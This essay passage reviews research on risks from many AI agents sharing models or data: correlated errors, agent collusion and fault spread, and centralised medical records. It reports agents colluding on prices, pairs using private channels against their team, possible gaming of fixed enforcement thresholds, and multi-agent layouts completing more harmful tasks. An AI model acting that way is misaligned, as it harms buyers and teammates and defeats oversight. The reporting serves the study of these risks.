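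The correlation is even higher for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. However, the human range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions. An event that surprises everyone pushes all forecasters' errors in the same direction, so a set of questions with many surprises would raise the correlation for people too.

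Models can share errors partly because they learn from overlapping data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses the case where several models learn from a single dataset. If the dataset contains nobody from a small group, no model has any basis for handling that group correctly, and all of them may fail on the same people. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare cause of numbness. A random sample of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of including no such case, and a sample of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance.

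Training another model on the same records does not solve this problem, because the same patients are still missing. It can help if the error came from chance during training, such as the random numbers a model starts with, because the new model may not repeat the error. Companies that want independent second opinions therefore need to know why a model failed. If the cause was missing data, they need new data, and switching suppliers may not provide it.

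Shared errors also affect how developers measure progress, because developers often use one model to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models because it sometimes rejected their correct answers. Developers can estimate the size of this distortion by having humans check a few answers.

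### Whether different models have the same ideas

Many requests to a chatbot have no single right answer, so researchers cannot compare models' error rates on them. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave such requests to more than seventy models and reported detailed results for 25. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 requests and scored how similar the responses were in meaning. Responses from different models were on average 71% to 82% similar.

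When Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, the responses appeared to form two groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". More random output settings did not remove the repetition.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this but leave open whether the hivemind is real. Their own analysis of the time metaphors did not find two groups. They also object that the similarity scores look high only when compared with scores for responses to unrelated requests. Two descriptions of a phone case will resemble each other more than either resembles a poem, whoever writes them. Jiang and colleagues had warned that unrelated responses were only a reference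 for the scale. With a stricter comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues still found some excess similarity, but suitable instructions made the responses more varied.

The best comparison would be with people responding to the same requests. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that language models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. The effect is probably real, but the figures of 71% to 82% are weak evidence of its size. There is stronger evidence that models share mistakes than that they share ideas.

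The effects also depend on what people do with the responses. Similar birthday poems do little harm, but if a thousand people ask for a business idea, those who get similar ideas will compete with one another. Hedden and Raghavan expect such competition to limit the problem. Drug companies that used the same algorithm would still have reason to pursue different compounds, because only one company can patent each. This argument applies to companies that watch their rivals, but a person choosing a business or a subject to study may not know how many others have received the same suggestion.

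### When the service itself fails

An outage at one provider can cut off all its users at once. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT, OpenAI's video generator Sora and the interface through which other companies use its models became slow or unavailable for more than four hours. According to OpenAI, new monitoring software had overloaded the systems that manage its servers. The models' weights were undamaged, but people could not reach them. Every company whose agents depended on OpenAI had the same problem, however different those agents were.

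This kind of failure comes from sharing an operator, and it can stop thousands of agents at once without any fault spreading between them. Using several of that operator's models gives no protection. A model from another company does, as long as it doesn't depend on the same infrastructure and the company has enough spare capacity for everyone who switches at once. Separate infrastructure can be hard to ensure, because many AI companies depend on the same few cloud providers.

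An outage is easier to notice than a wrong answer. If a clinic's triage agent stops responding, the staff know to use another system or call a nurse. If the agent keeps classifying numb hands as harmless, the clinic may not notice, and another company's model may well make the same mistake. To catch it, the clinic needs evidence from a source other than an AI model, such as a nerve test.

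## Harms that arise between agents

Some harms arise only when agents interact, and can do so even if each agent does its own job well. They differ from errors that agents make separately, as when two chatbots both underestimate the danger of a numb hand. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts harms from interaction by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but choose incompatible actions. Agents with different goals conflict when they reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Agents collude when they cooperate and people do not want them to, as when competing sellers keep prices high.

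### What a single system would change

Hammond and colleagues produced miscoordination by simulating drivers making way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it. The two trained models together failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

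A single system directing every car would remove the problem by picking one side for all of them. Separate agents could also solve it if they had time to exchange a message. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents improve, except where agents must decide in a split second or communication is impractical.

Conflict is harder to remove. Suppose five agents each run a fishing boat on a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. If the fish left at the end of each month double, up to 100 tonnes, each boat can take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If one boat takes 5 tonnes more, the lake has 10 tonnes fewer the next month. All five boats share that loss, so the boat that took more gains 5 tonnes and loses about 2. But if every boat takes 15 tonnes a month, the lake is empty in the second month. The GovSim benchmark tested 15 language models in similar situations involving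 a lake, a pasture and industrial pollution. Even with the most advanced models, the shared resource survived only 54% of the time.

More capable agents would not necessarily do better, because some conflicts come from private information. Suppose a seller values a car at $8,000, and the seller's agent knows only that the buyer values it at either $9,000 or $12,000, with equal probability. Asking $9,000 earns a certain $1,000, while asking $12,000 earns $4,000 half the time, or $2,000 on average. A clever agent therefore asks $12,000, and half the time there is no sale, even though any price between $8,000 and $9,000 would have benefited both sides.

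A single system in charge of all five boats could hold the total catch at 50 tonnes, and a system that knew both people's valuations could always arrange the sale. This would prevent the waste, but the system would also have to decide how much fish each owner gets and what the buyer pays. People could still disagree about those decisions, which would now be up to whoever controls the system.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate collusion with German petrol stations, many of which began using adaptive pricing software in 2017. The software raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets generally. They think this strongly suggests that the algorithms learned to collude. However, software that predicts demand better could also raise margins, so the cause cannot be determined from these figures alone.

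If one system set the prices at both stations, it would have no second agent to collude with, but drivers would face a monopoly that could charge at least as much. Miscoordination is therefore the only one of these harms that a single system removes without introducing another in its place.

Two copies of a model can still work for rival stations, so sharing a model does not by itself have these effects. It might make cooperation easier, though, because each copy could reason that the other will probably choose as it does. Some decision theorists accept this reasoning. It would help copies preserve a lake, but also fix prices.

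### Language models in a simulated market

Economists had already found that simple learning programs can settle on high prices without communicating. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two agents each ran a firm that could make two products. They could not talk to each other, but they saw the quantities, prices and profits of up to 30 past rounds and kept notes on their plans.

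The study was designed to replicate an experiment by Lin and colleagues, whose figures show why such firms might divide the market. The price of each product is 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is the two firms' combined output of it. One firm can make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are reversed.

| Each firm's output | Price | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
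| Competition: 47 of its cheap product, 27 of the other | 63.33 | 1,444 |
| Full division: 60 of its cheap product, none of the other | 70.00 | 1,800 |
| Partial division: 80 of its cheap product, 5 of the other | 57.50 | 1,438 |

In the first row, each firm does the best it can given the other's output. In the second, each keeps out of the other's market, and both earn more. Either firm could make an extra 200 in one round by selling 20 units of its rival's product. But if the rival responded by competing again, both firms would earn 356 less in every later round than under full division. A firm that expects the game to continue therefore has a reason to stay out of its rival's market, even without an agreement.

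Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each with itself and with the other two. They ran 90 markets under each of three sets of rules. A run counted as severe collusion if the firms specialised, or dominated their own product's market, far more than they would under competition.

| Rules | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 71.1% |
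| A written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Published rules with sanctions | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The written ban made little difference, and when GPT-5 Mini played against itself, it colluded more with the ban than without it. Under the third set of rules, an ordinary program monitored the market figures. It could warn a firm, fine it 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, or suspend it from the market. Firms that returned to competition could earn credits that reduced later penalties.

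Sanctions should deter a purely self-interested firm if *pS* ≥ Δπ, where *p* is the chance of a penalty, *S* its cost and Δπ the gain from colluding. In the example, the gain is 356 a round and a 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so the fine would be enough if the firm expected to pay it at least 56% of the time. In practice, the agents usually changed their behaviour only after receiving a penalty. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and penalised at least one agent in 81 of the 90 runs.

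Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of copies of the same model, so mixing models gave no protection. This is also evidence against the idea that copies collude more easily, at least in this market.

Enforcement changed the agents' behaviour, but the results are weaker evidence about whether buyers benefited. The program penalised the same patterns of specialisation and concentration that the researchers used to score collusion, so an agent that learned to avoid fines would also be scored as less collusive. Those patterns do not always mean high prices. Lin and colleagues often saw quantities of roughly 80 and 5, as in the last row of the first table, where the price is lower than under competition. Total profits fell by about 16% under the sanctions, but the fines themselves accounted for some of that. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that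 agents might learn to game fixed thresholds, and that real markets have contracts, new competitors and many other features that theirs lacked.

### Private channels between teammates

Agents can also collude within a team that works for a single principal. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents three kinds of shared task: transferring patients and supplies between hospitals, dividing up software work, and scheduling meetings. Normally all the agents talked on one public channel. The researchers then gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel as well, without suggesting that they use it to collude.

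Another AI model read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5. The researchers also measured whether the pair gained from its actions. For each agent, they calculated how much more it could have earned if it alone had chosen differently. If the two agents each missed out on 2 points and their teammates each missed out on 5, the pair had an advantage of 3.

With the private channel, the pair's advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models tested. If the channel had no effect, about half of the models would show a rise by chance. The average rise was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, which is compatible with no effect. One model, GPT-4.1 mini, showed a clear gain in a larger follow-up, but the researchers had picked it because it scored high the first time. When they told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models.

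The messages changed more reliably. Their average collusion score rose by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71), though this may not always have been collusion. In one example, an agent privately tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicates, which sounds like ordinary teamwork. A private channel also gives the pair more room to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues could not separate the effect of the extra communication from the effect of secrecy.

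So the audit provides good evidence that agents with a private channel use it to coordinate, but weak evidence that they turn against their team unprompted. It may still understate the danger over longer periods, because each task ended after one set of choices, which left no time for a plan to develop as one did in the Hugging Face incident.

In the hospital task, agents instructed to collude also succeeded more reliably when one of them controlled the shared supplies. This suggests that the agents that others depend on are the most worth monitoring.

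### How a fault spreads

Agents can also harm one another by accidentally passing on a false claim, a corrupted file or a mistaken instruction. If each affected agent deals with 10 others and has a 15% chance of passing the fault to each, every case causes 1.5 new ones on average, and the number of new cases grows by half at each step. Starting from one agent, there would be about 58 new cases at the tenth step and 3,300 at the twentieth. At a 5% chance, each case causes an average of only half a new one, and the fault dies out after reaching an average of two agents, including the first. The turning point is 10%, where each case causes one more on average.

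Even at 15%, a fault that begins with one agent dies out by chance about 37% of the time. The calculation assumes that every contact is with a new agent and that nobody repairs the affected ones. Repeated contacts and repairs would both slow the spread.

Faults spread more easily between identical models because a message that misleads one copy will probably mislead the next. Suppose that each faulty agent has ten contacts, and that only agents running a certain model can pick up the fault, each with a 15% chance. If all ten contacts run that model, each case causes 1.5 new ones on average. If only a third of agents run it, the average falls to 0.5 and the fault dies out. But variety protects the network only if the other models have different weaknesses. If agents running those models had a 9% chance of picking up the fault, each case would cause 1.1 new ones, and the fault would still spread,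 though more slowly. This last case may be the most realistic, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single corrupted image affected a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, reaching a thousand agents takes about 10 steps and reaching a million takes only about 20.

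Errors can also build up as text passes along a chain. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with jokes. After each rewrite, they tested whether the model could still answer ten factual questions about the original article. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of about 6% of the remaining facts each time. Some of those facts may have been left out rather than distorted, and current models would probably do better. But a reader at the end of such a chain would have no way to know how many times the text had been rewritten.

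More connections between agents do not always increase harm, because they can carry corrections as well as errors. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' tests, several agents each spread a different false claim about a teammate. Belief in the claims often stayed low in networks where any two agents were at most two steps apart, because honest agents could check with their neighbours.

A fault in a single system's weights does not spread this way, because it is present in every conversation from the start. When a fault spreads among many agents, operators may have time to notice it and isolate the affected agents.

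### Dividing up the work

A company may split one task among several agents, for example by having one plan the work and others carry out parts of it. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects resistance to misuse by testing 13 layouts on harmful and harmless tasks in a web browser, on a computer desktop and in programming.

Most multi-agent layouts were more vulnerable than a single agent, though some were less so. In Hagag and colleagues' browser tests with GPT-4o, a single agent completed 10% of the harmful tasks, while multi-agent layouts that differed only in how the agents divided their roles completed between 3% and 38%. The most vulnerable layout was slightly better than the single agent at harmless tasks, so a company that tested only for usefulness might well have chosen it.

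One likely reason is that an agent handling a single step may not see enough of the task to recognise that the whole is harmful. These agents all worked for the same user, so conflicting interests did not cause the weakness. No layout was safest in all three settings, so a company has to test its own design rather than pick one from a list.

### Where experts rank these risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to assess 24 risks from AI over the following five years. The study had three rounds and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

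Experts did not rate multi-agent risks among the five most severe, which were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Multi-agent risks were also outside the top five when each expert chose the three risks that concerned them most. Centralisation of power, which is more obviously a danger of a single shared system, was in both lists, and 23.5% of the experts chose it as a top concern.

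The experts still gave every one of the 24 risks, including those from agents interacting, more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. The risk categories also overlap, so an expert could have counted an attack by a group of agents as a cyberattack. The survey took place before the Hugging Face incident, which might have changed some answers.

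### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The main objection to this research is that most of it comes from simulations with few agents. The Cournot market had two firms, and many of the COLOSSEUM tests used small teams running copies of one model. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 agent safety tests and found that most used restricted, artificial environments, and that the realism of the environment affected the results. They also ran twelve models on four tests and found no sign that the tests ranked the models in a similar order. None of the four covered multi-agent risks, but the finding is a reason not to rely on any single benchmark.

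Small simulations may exaggerate some harms and understate others. Two firms can easily watch each other, and each extra competitor might undercut the rest, so experiments with two firms probably overstate how much firms would collude in larger markets. This fits the evidence from German petrol stations, where margins rose less outside two-competitor markets. Small tests probably understate how far faults spread, because a fault in a team of six agents soon runs out of agents to reach but could keep spreading among thousands.

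The clearest evidence from real markets concerns pricing software, which is much simpler than an agent built on a language model. Besides the German case, Hammond and colleagues cite a study that documented collusion between algorithms on the largest online marketplace in Belgium and the Netherlands, where sellers compete to have their offer shown most prominently on a product's page.

In 2011, two bots on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook for about $24 million. Simple rules are enough to cause this. If one bot always set its price 30% above its rival's and the rival always set its price 2% below, a $50 book would pass $24 million after 55 rounds. Neither seller could have wanted that price, so this was a feedback loop rather than successful collusion.

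There is much less evidence about language-model agents in use. Neither Moltbook nor the Hugging Face incident shows what happens when agents bargain on behalf of principals with opposed interests, as a patient's agent and an insurer's would. Researchers could find out by following the German study's approach and comparing how often insurers approve nerve tests, and how long approval takes, before and after both sides start using agents.

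## One system holding everyone's medical data

On 12 February 2025, Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, urged governments at the World Governments Summit in Dubai to gather all their countries' data in one place for an AI to read. He said that anyone who wants a country's data now has to go to 3,000 databases, but that with a single database you could "ask whatever question you like", according to *Larry Ellison wants the U.S. to ‘unify all the national data’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

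The World Governments Summit's *Oracle CTO* (2025) reports that Ellison wanted to give the AI diagnostic data, electronic health records and genomic data to improve a population's health. He expected earlier diagnoses, better treatments and lower costs. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle’s Ellison Calls for Governments to Unify Data to Feed AI* (2025) names the UK and the United Arab Emirates as examples of countries with rich data. Oracle sells databases and has sold medical records software since it bought Cerner in 2022, so Ellison has a commercial interest in the idea, though he may still be right.

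His proposal serves two purposes that require different data. A doctor or chatbot advising the woman with the numb hand would ideally see her whole medical history, but nobody else's. Researchers trying to find out which drugs cause numbness need data about millions of people, but rarely need to know who those people are. Storing everyone's data in one place would serve both purposes, but it would also create risks that scattered records do not.

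### What a larger population reveals

Suppose a drug has a side effect that affects 1 patient in 100,000. A hospital that gives the drug to 5,000 patients has about a 5% chance of seeing at least one case (1 − 0.99999⁵⁰⁰⁰). A country that gives it to 3 million patients can expect 30 cases.

Those 30 cases may be hard to recognise, because the same illness can have other causes. If it also strikes 1 person in 50,000 without the drug, the country will see about 90 cases instead of 60. Chance typically moves a count of 60 up or down by about 8, its square root, so an excess of 30 stands out. A region with 300,000 patients would see 9 cases instead of 6, and chance moves a count of 6 by more than 2, so nobody could confidently attribute the 3 extra cases to the drug.

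A larger dataset helps less when effects are common. If one treatment helps 60% of patients and another helps 50%, a trial with about 400 patients on each has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. More data also doesn't correct a consistent bias. If doctors give a new drug mainly to their sickest patients, the drug will look dangerous whether a study uses 3,000 records or 3 million, and the larger study will seem more convincing.

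### Models trained on medical histories

Several teams have trained models on medical records much as AI companies train chatbots on text. Each model reads a patient's diagnoses in order and learns to predict what comes next.

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, adapted the design of GPT-2, an early language model, to build Delphi-2M. They trained it on data from 402,799 volunteers in UK Biobank, a research project with about 500,000 participants. The model uses a person's diagnoses, their age at each one, and their sex, weight, smoking and drinking to estimate their daily risk of 1,256 diagnoses and of death. It has 2.2 million parameters, far fewer than the models behind chatbots.

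The team measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random person who developed a disease than to a random person who did not. A score of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Among people of similar age and the same sex, Delphi-2M averaged 0.76, and 0.70 when predicting ten years ahead. It did about as well as the risk scores doctors already use for heart disease and dementia, but it predicted diabetes less well than a single blood test does.

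Delphi-2M can also simulate a person's future health, but its simulations are often wrong about individuals. When Shmatko and colleagues simulated people's health from the age of 60, about 17% of the predicted diagnoses for the first year were correct, compared with 12–13% for guesses based on age and sex alone. The simulations were much better for groups, and closely matched actual disease rates among people in their early seventies. The model therefore seems more useful for planning how many cancer clinics a region needs than for telling one patient what will happen to them.

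Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, has far more data. Its Cosmos database combines more than 300 million patient records from 310 health systems and merges the records of patients who have used several of them. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models called Comet on 115 billion events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, from the records of 118 million of these patients.

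Comet predicts outcomes by generating many possible futures for a patient. If it generates 60 versions of the next two years and a stroke occurs in six, it estimates the risk at 10%. Waxler and colleagues compared Comet on 78 tasks with models they had built separately for each task. The largest Comet model matched or beat the specialised models on most of them. For instance, it scored an AUC of 0.770 at predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, against 0.717 for the best specialised model.

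Comet did worse than the specialised models at predicting heart attacks and strokes in patients with high cholesterol. In predicting first cases of six diseases, it did better on only one by AUC, but on all six by a measure better suited to rare events. The method may explain some of this weakness. Each disease developed in fewer than 1.5% of patients, but Comet estimates risk from 60 simulated futures, so the lowest risk it can report above zero is 1 in 60, or 1.7%.

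Comet also flagged many patients weeks before their diagnosis. Their doctors could already have suspected the disease and ordered tests that appear in the record, so these early flags may be less impressive than they sound. Waxler and colleagues did not test whether Comet works equally well for different groups of patients, or whether it helps doctors in practice.

The three Comet models improved with size, but this is weaker evidence for pooling records than it appears. The training records contain about 136 billion tokens, and the largest model was trained on 1.7 trillion, so it must have gone through the records about twelve times. The middle model went through them about once, so the improvement between the two came from a bigger model and more computing, not from more patients. This does not prove that ten million patients would have been enough, because a smaller collection might not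 have supported so large a model. Shmatko and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since Delphi's predictions improved when they trained it on more people's data.

Neither study shows that a larger collection of data is a representative sample. UK Biobank's volunteers are whiter, richer and better educated than the British population. Delphi-2M's predictions also reflect where its data came from. Hospitals diagnose most cases of septicaemia, but the data include hospital records for only some participants. The model predicts septicaemia at eight times the rate for people who have any other hospital record as for people who have none, and part of that difference is probably due to missing records rather than better health in the second group.

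### Why NHS England paused Foresight

The closest thing to Ellison's proposal in medicine is an English model called Foresight. Researchers at two London universities trained it on the records of about 57 million people, nearly everyone in England, in a secure computer system run by NHS England. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the records contain over 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, including hospital admissions and vaccinations. The lead researcher explains in UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* that the team wanted data on the whole population because a model can make predictions about rare conditions and small groups only if its training data includes them.

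In June 2025 NHS England paused the Foresight project for a review by its data protection officer, after a complaint from the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. The two bodies said they had not known that Foresight was learning from family doctors' data, which the NHS had collected for Covid-19 research. They had asked NHS England to stop the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law. RCGP (2025) described its worry as data "being used beyond its scope".

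The doctors objected to the purpose for which the records were used. They did not accuse anyone of stealing or leaking them. The data and the model had stayed inside the secure system, and the companies that supplied the computing could not see either. The researchers' own slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), noted that the data were available only for Covid-related research. NHS England can reply that Foresight was meant to predict health outcomes after the pandemic, which is arguably Covid research. But its page says the team also plans uses beyond Covid, and a model that predicts thousands of kinds of medical event is hard to confine to one disease.

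Patients had little chance to find out about the project. In a complaint to the Information Commissioner, the campaign group medConfidential (2025) wrote that the project began in 2023, but the only relevant line in the NHS's public register of data uses dated from 2020 and did not describe it.

NHS England's page, last edited in July 2025, describes Foresight as paused. medConfidential claims in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that the project has not been resubmitted for approval, and that before the pause the team never asked officials to clear any results for release. If the second claim is true, there is no public evidence of how well Foresight predicts anything. medConfidential is a determined opponent of the project, but the researchers could refute that claim by producing the cleared results.

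Similar disputes arose before and after Foresight. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed to give Google DeepMind partial records of about 1.6 million patients, and the Information Commissioner later ruled that the trust had broken data protection law, as Inside Privacy reported. In February 2026 the government directed NHS England to share the family doctors' Covid data for wider research on people who have consented to take part. Some of this data is to go to UK Biobank, whose volunteers agreed to let researchers use their health records, so the case for sharing is stronger than it was for Foresight. medConfidential still objects, in *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you*, that the NHS collected the data under a promise to use it only for the pandemic.

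These cases point to a conflict in Ellison's proposal that better security would not remove. People usually consent to particular uses of their records, but a single store is attractive because it can later be used to answer questions nobody had thought of. A government can reduce the conflict by having an independent body approve each new question, which makes the store slower to use, or by asking patients for broad consent in advance, which requires them to trust whoever will be in charge later.

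### Facts that never reach the record

Patients who distrust a medical database can withhold information from their doctors. In a US survey by Agaku, Adisa and colleagues (2014), about one in eight adults had at some point done so with a health professional because of worries about privacy or security. This suggests that trust affects what medical records contain, but the survey did not compare people with records in large and small databases, so it does not show that pooling records makes the problem worse.

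Missing facts can cause errors in a model that adding more patients will not fix. Suppose 10% of people drink heavily, and half of them hide it. A disease affects 4% of heavy drinkers and 1% of everyone else. Among people whose records do not mention heavy drinking, the rate will be about 1.2%, because hidden drinkers make up only about 5% of that group. A model trained on these records, however many there are, will give a hidden drinker a risk of 1.2% when the real risk is 4%.

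Doctors can also withhold data from a national store, even if patients do nothing. In May 2026 the BMA encouraged family doctors in England to stop sharing patient data outside their practices during a contract dispute, as Tonkin (2026) reported in *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data*. The BMA expected patient groups to welcome this because of concern about breaches at UK Biobank and about Palantir, an American data company that works for the NHS.

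### One large breach or many small ones

Suppose a country has 60 million medical records, and any store of records has a 1% chance each year of a breach that exposes everything in it. The country can keep the records in one store or divide them equally among 100 stores with independent risks.

| | One store | 100 stores |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of records exposed per year | 600,000 | 600,000 |
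| Chance of at least one breach in a year | 1% | 63% |
| Chance of exposing 3 million records or more in a year | 1% | 0.3% |
| Chance of exposing all 60 million in a year | 1% | Practically zero |

If the data is split among 100 stores, the country will have a breach in most years, but nearly always a small one. A single store will probably go decades without a breach, but over 30 years there is a 26% chance of one that exposes everyone's data.

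Real stores will not have equal risks. A national store can afford better security than a small clinic, and if this cut its yearly risk to 0.2%, the average loss would fall to 120,000 records a year. But 60 million records are a far more attractive target, and Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into the US Treasury only months before Ellison spoke. The 100 stores may not be independent either, because if they all run the same software, one flaw could expose them all, just as copies of a model can share a blind spot.

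The attack on Change Healthcare shows how much damage the failure of one concentrated service can do. Change, an American company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, passes claims and payments between insurers and a large share of the country's hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. In February 2024, criminals used a stolen password to log in to one of its remote-access portals. UnitedHealth's chief executive later told Congress that the portal did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Nine days after logging in, the intruders encrypted the company's systems, and Change disconnected them to contain the attack.

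Pharmacies then could not check patients' insurance, and clinics went unpaid for weeks. When the American Hospital Association surveyed hospitals in March, 74% reported a direct effect on patient care. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million, but a second criminal group then claimed to have the data and demanded more. The company eventually estimated that about 193 million people were affected, more than half the US population.

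A single store of medical records that an AI read from would share the two features that made the attack on Change Healthcare so harmful, although Change was not a medical AI and also held insurance claims and billing data. If the operator had to disconnect the store, most of the country's clinics would stop at once until the service was restored, for example from backups. A breach would expose most of the country's records together, and the diagnoses and genomes in them could not be made secret again.

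People with legitimate access can cause a breach without breaking in. In June 2026, three Palantir engineers had administrative access to the NDIT, a national NHS data platform, to support it at all hours. Another 33 engineers from various suppliers had more limited access, according to NHS England. These figures show that the operator of such a store has to trust some outsiders, though they are not evidence of misuse.

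### Identifying people without their names

Operators usually remove names and addresses from records before researchers see them. This reduces the harm if the data leak, but the remaining details are often enough to identify people.

In April 2026 the British government confirmed that sellers had listed UK Biobank data on Alibaba, a Chinese shopping site. At least one of the three listings appeared to cover all 500,000 participants, the group from which Delphi-2M learned. According to Xtalks' *500,000 UK Biobank Records Leaked and Listed for Sale on Alibaba*, accredited organisations had downloaded the data with permission rather than by hacking UK Biobank, and the government said nobody had bought it. The listings contained no names but included sex and month and year of birth, according to teiss' *UK Biobank data breach exposes health records of 500,000 volunteers online*.

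Sex and month of birth alone identify almost nobody in UK Biobank. Its participants were born over roughly 400 months, so there are about 800 combinations of the two, each shared by about 625 people. But suppose a file also contains the dates of hospital stays, and that 1 participant in 1,000 went into hospital on any given day. Someone who knows a colleague's sex, month of birth and one admission date will find, on average, fewer than one other person who matches. Someone who knows two admission dates will almost certainly find no other match, and can then read the rest of the colleague's record.

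A Guardian investigation cited by The Next Web found that researchers had exposed UK Biobank data dozens of times, often by accidentally posting it on the code-sharing site GitHub. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 participants. Between July and December 2025, UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices asking it to remove data.

Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* (2026) reports that UK Biobank suspended access to its platform and began a forensic investigation after the Alibaba listings. UK Biobank cannot recover copies that people have already made. The scale of the exposure came from pooling the data, because a researcher who needed data on one group of patients could download everyone's.

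### Whether the gains need one store

Many of the benefits of size do not require copying records into one place. In federated analysis, the records stay where they are, and each site sends out only results, such as counts or changes to a model. Suppose 600 hospitals have each given the drug to 5,000 patients. Each hospital counts its own cases of the side effect and reports the number. The total is 30, the same as if a central computer had counted all 3 million records.

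The same arithmetic works for training a model. At each step of training, a computer works out how to change the model's weights to reduce its errors on some records. If hospital *k* has *n*ₖ of the *N* patients and calculates an average change *g*ₖ from its own records, the combined change is

*g* = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *N*) *g*ₖ

If every hospital starts from the same weights and takes one training step on its own records, their combined update equals the one a central computer would have calculated from the pooled records. In practice, hospitals usually take several steps before they exchange results, because sending every step would be slow. Their models then drift apart between exchanges, especially if their patients differ, and the final model may be somewhat worse than one trained on pooled data.

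A trained model can also be used in another country. Shmatko and colleagues sent Delphi-2M's weights to Denmark and tested them, without retraining, on the records of 1.93 million Danes. The average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 on a similar test in the UK. Denmark could therefore benefit from British data without either country sending its patients' records abroad.

Federated analysis still has weaknesses. The sites have to record data in the same way, but hospitals often use different codes and units for the same test. Small clinics may lack the staff to take part, which leaves their patients out of the results. Researchers also cannot easily check an individual record to see whether a strange result is a discovery or a typing error.

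Separate hospitals also miss cases when patients use more than one of them. If a woman gets the drug at one hospital and falls ill near another, neither has a record of both events, so neither counts her as a case. If this happened to a third of patients with the side effect, the 600 hospitals would report 20 cases rather than 30. Cosmos avoids this because it merges each patient's records. Separate sites can link records by matching encrypted patient numbers, but they need a common number for each patient and some organisation to manage the matching.

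Results can also reveal facts about individuals. Suppose a clinic reports that 12 of its patients have HIV, then reports 11 when it excludes people born on 3 May 1961. If only one patient was born that day, anyone who knows who she is can work out that she has HIV. Changes to a model's weights can also leak information, and attackers have sometimes used them to reconstruct training examples.

### Secure environments and added noise

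In a secure research environment, the data sit in one place, approved researchers work there, and staff check whatever the researchers want to take out. This makes leaks less likely, but the environment is still a single store, and it works only if the operator enforces the rules. UK Biobank had such a platform, but it included a function for downloading all the data, according to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*. Foresight's environment apparently kept its data in, but that did not settle whether the researchers should have been using the data for that purpose.

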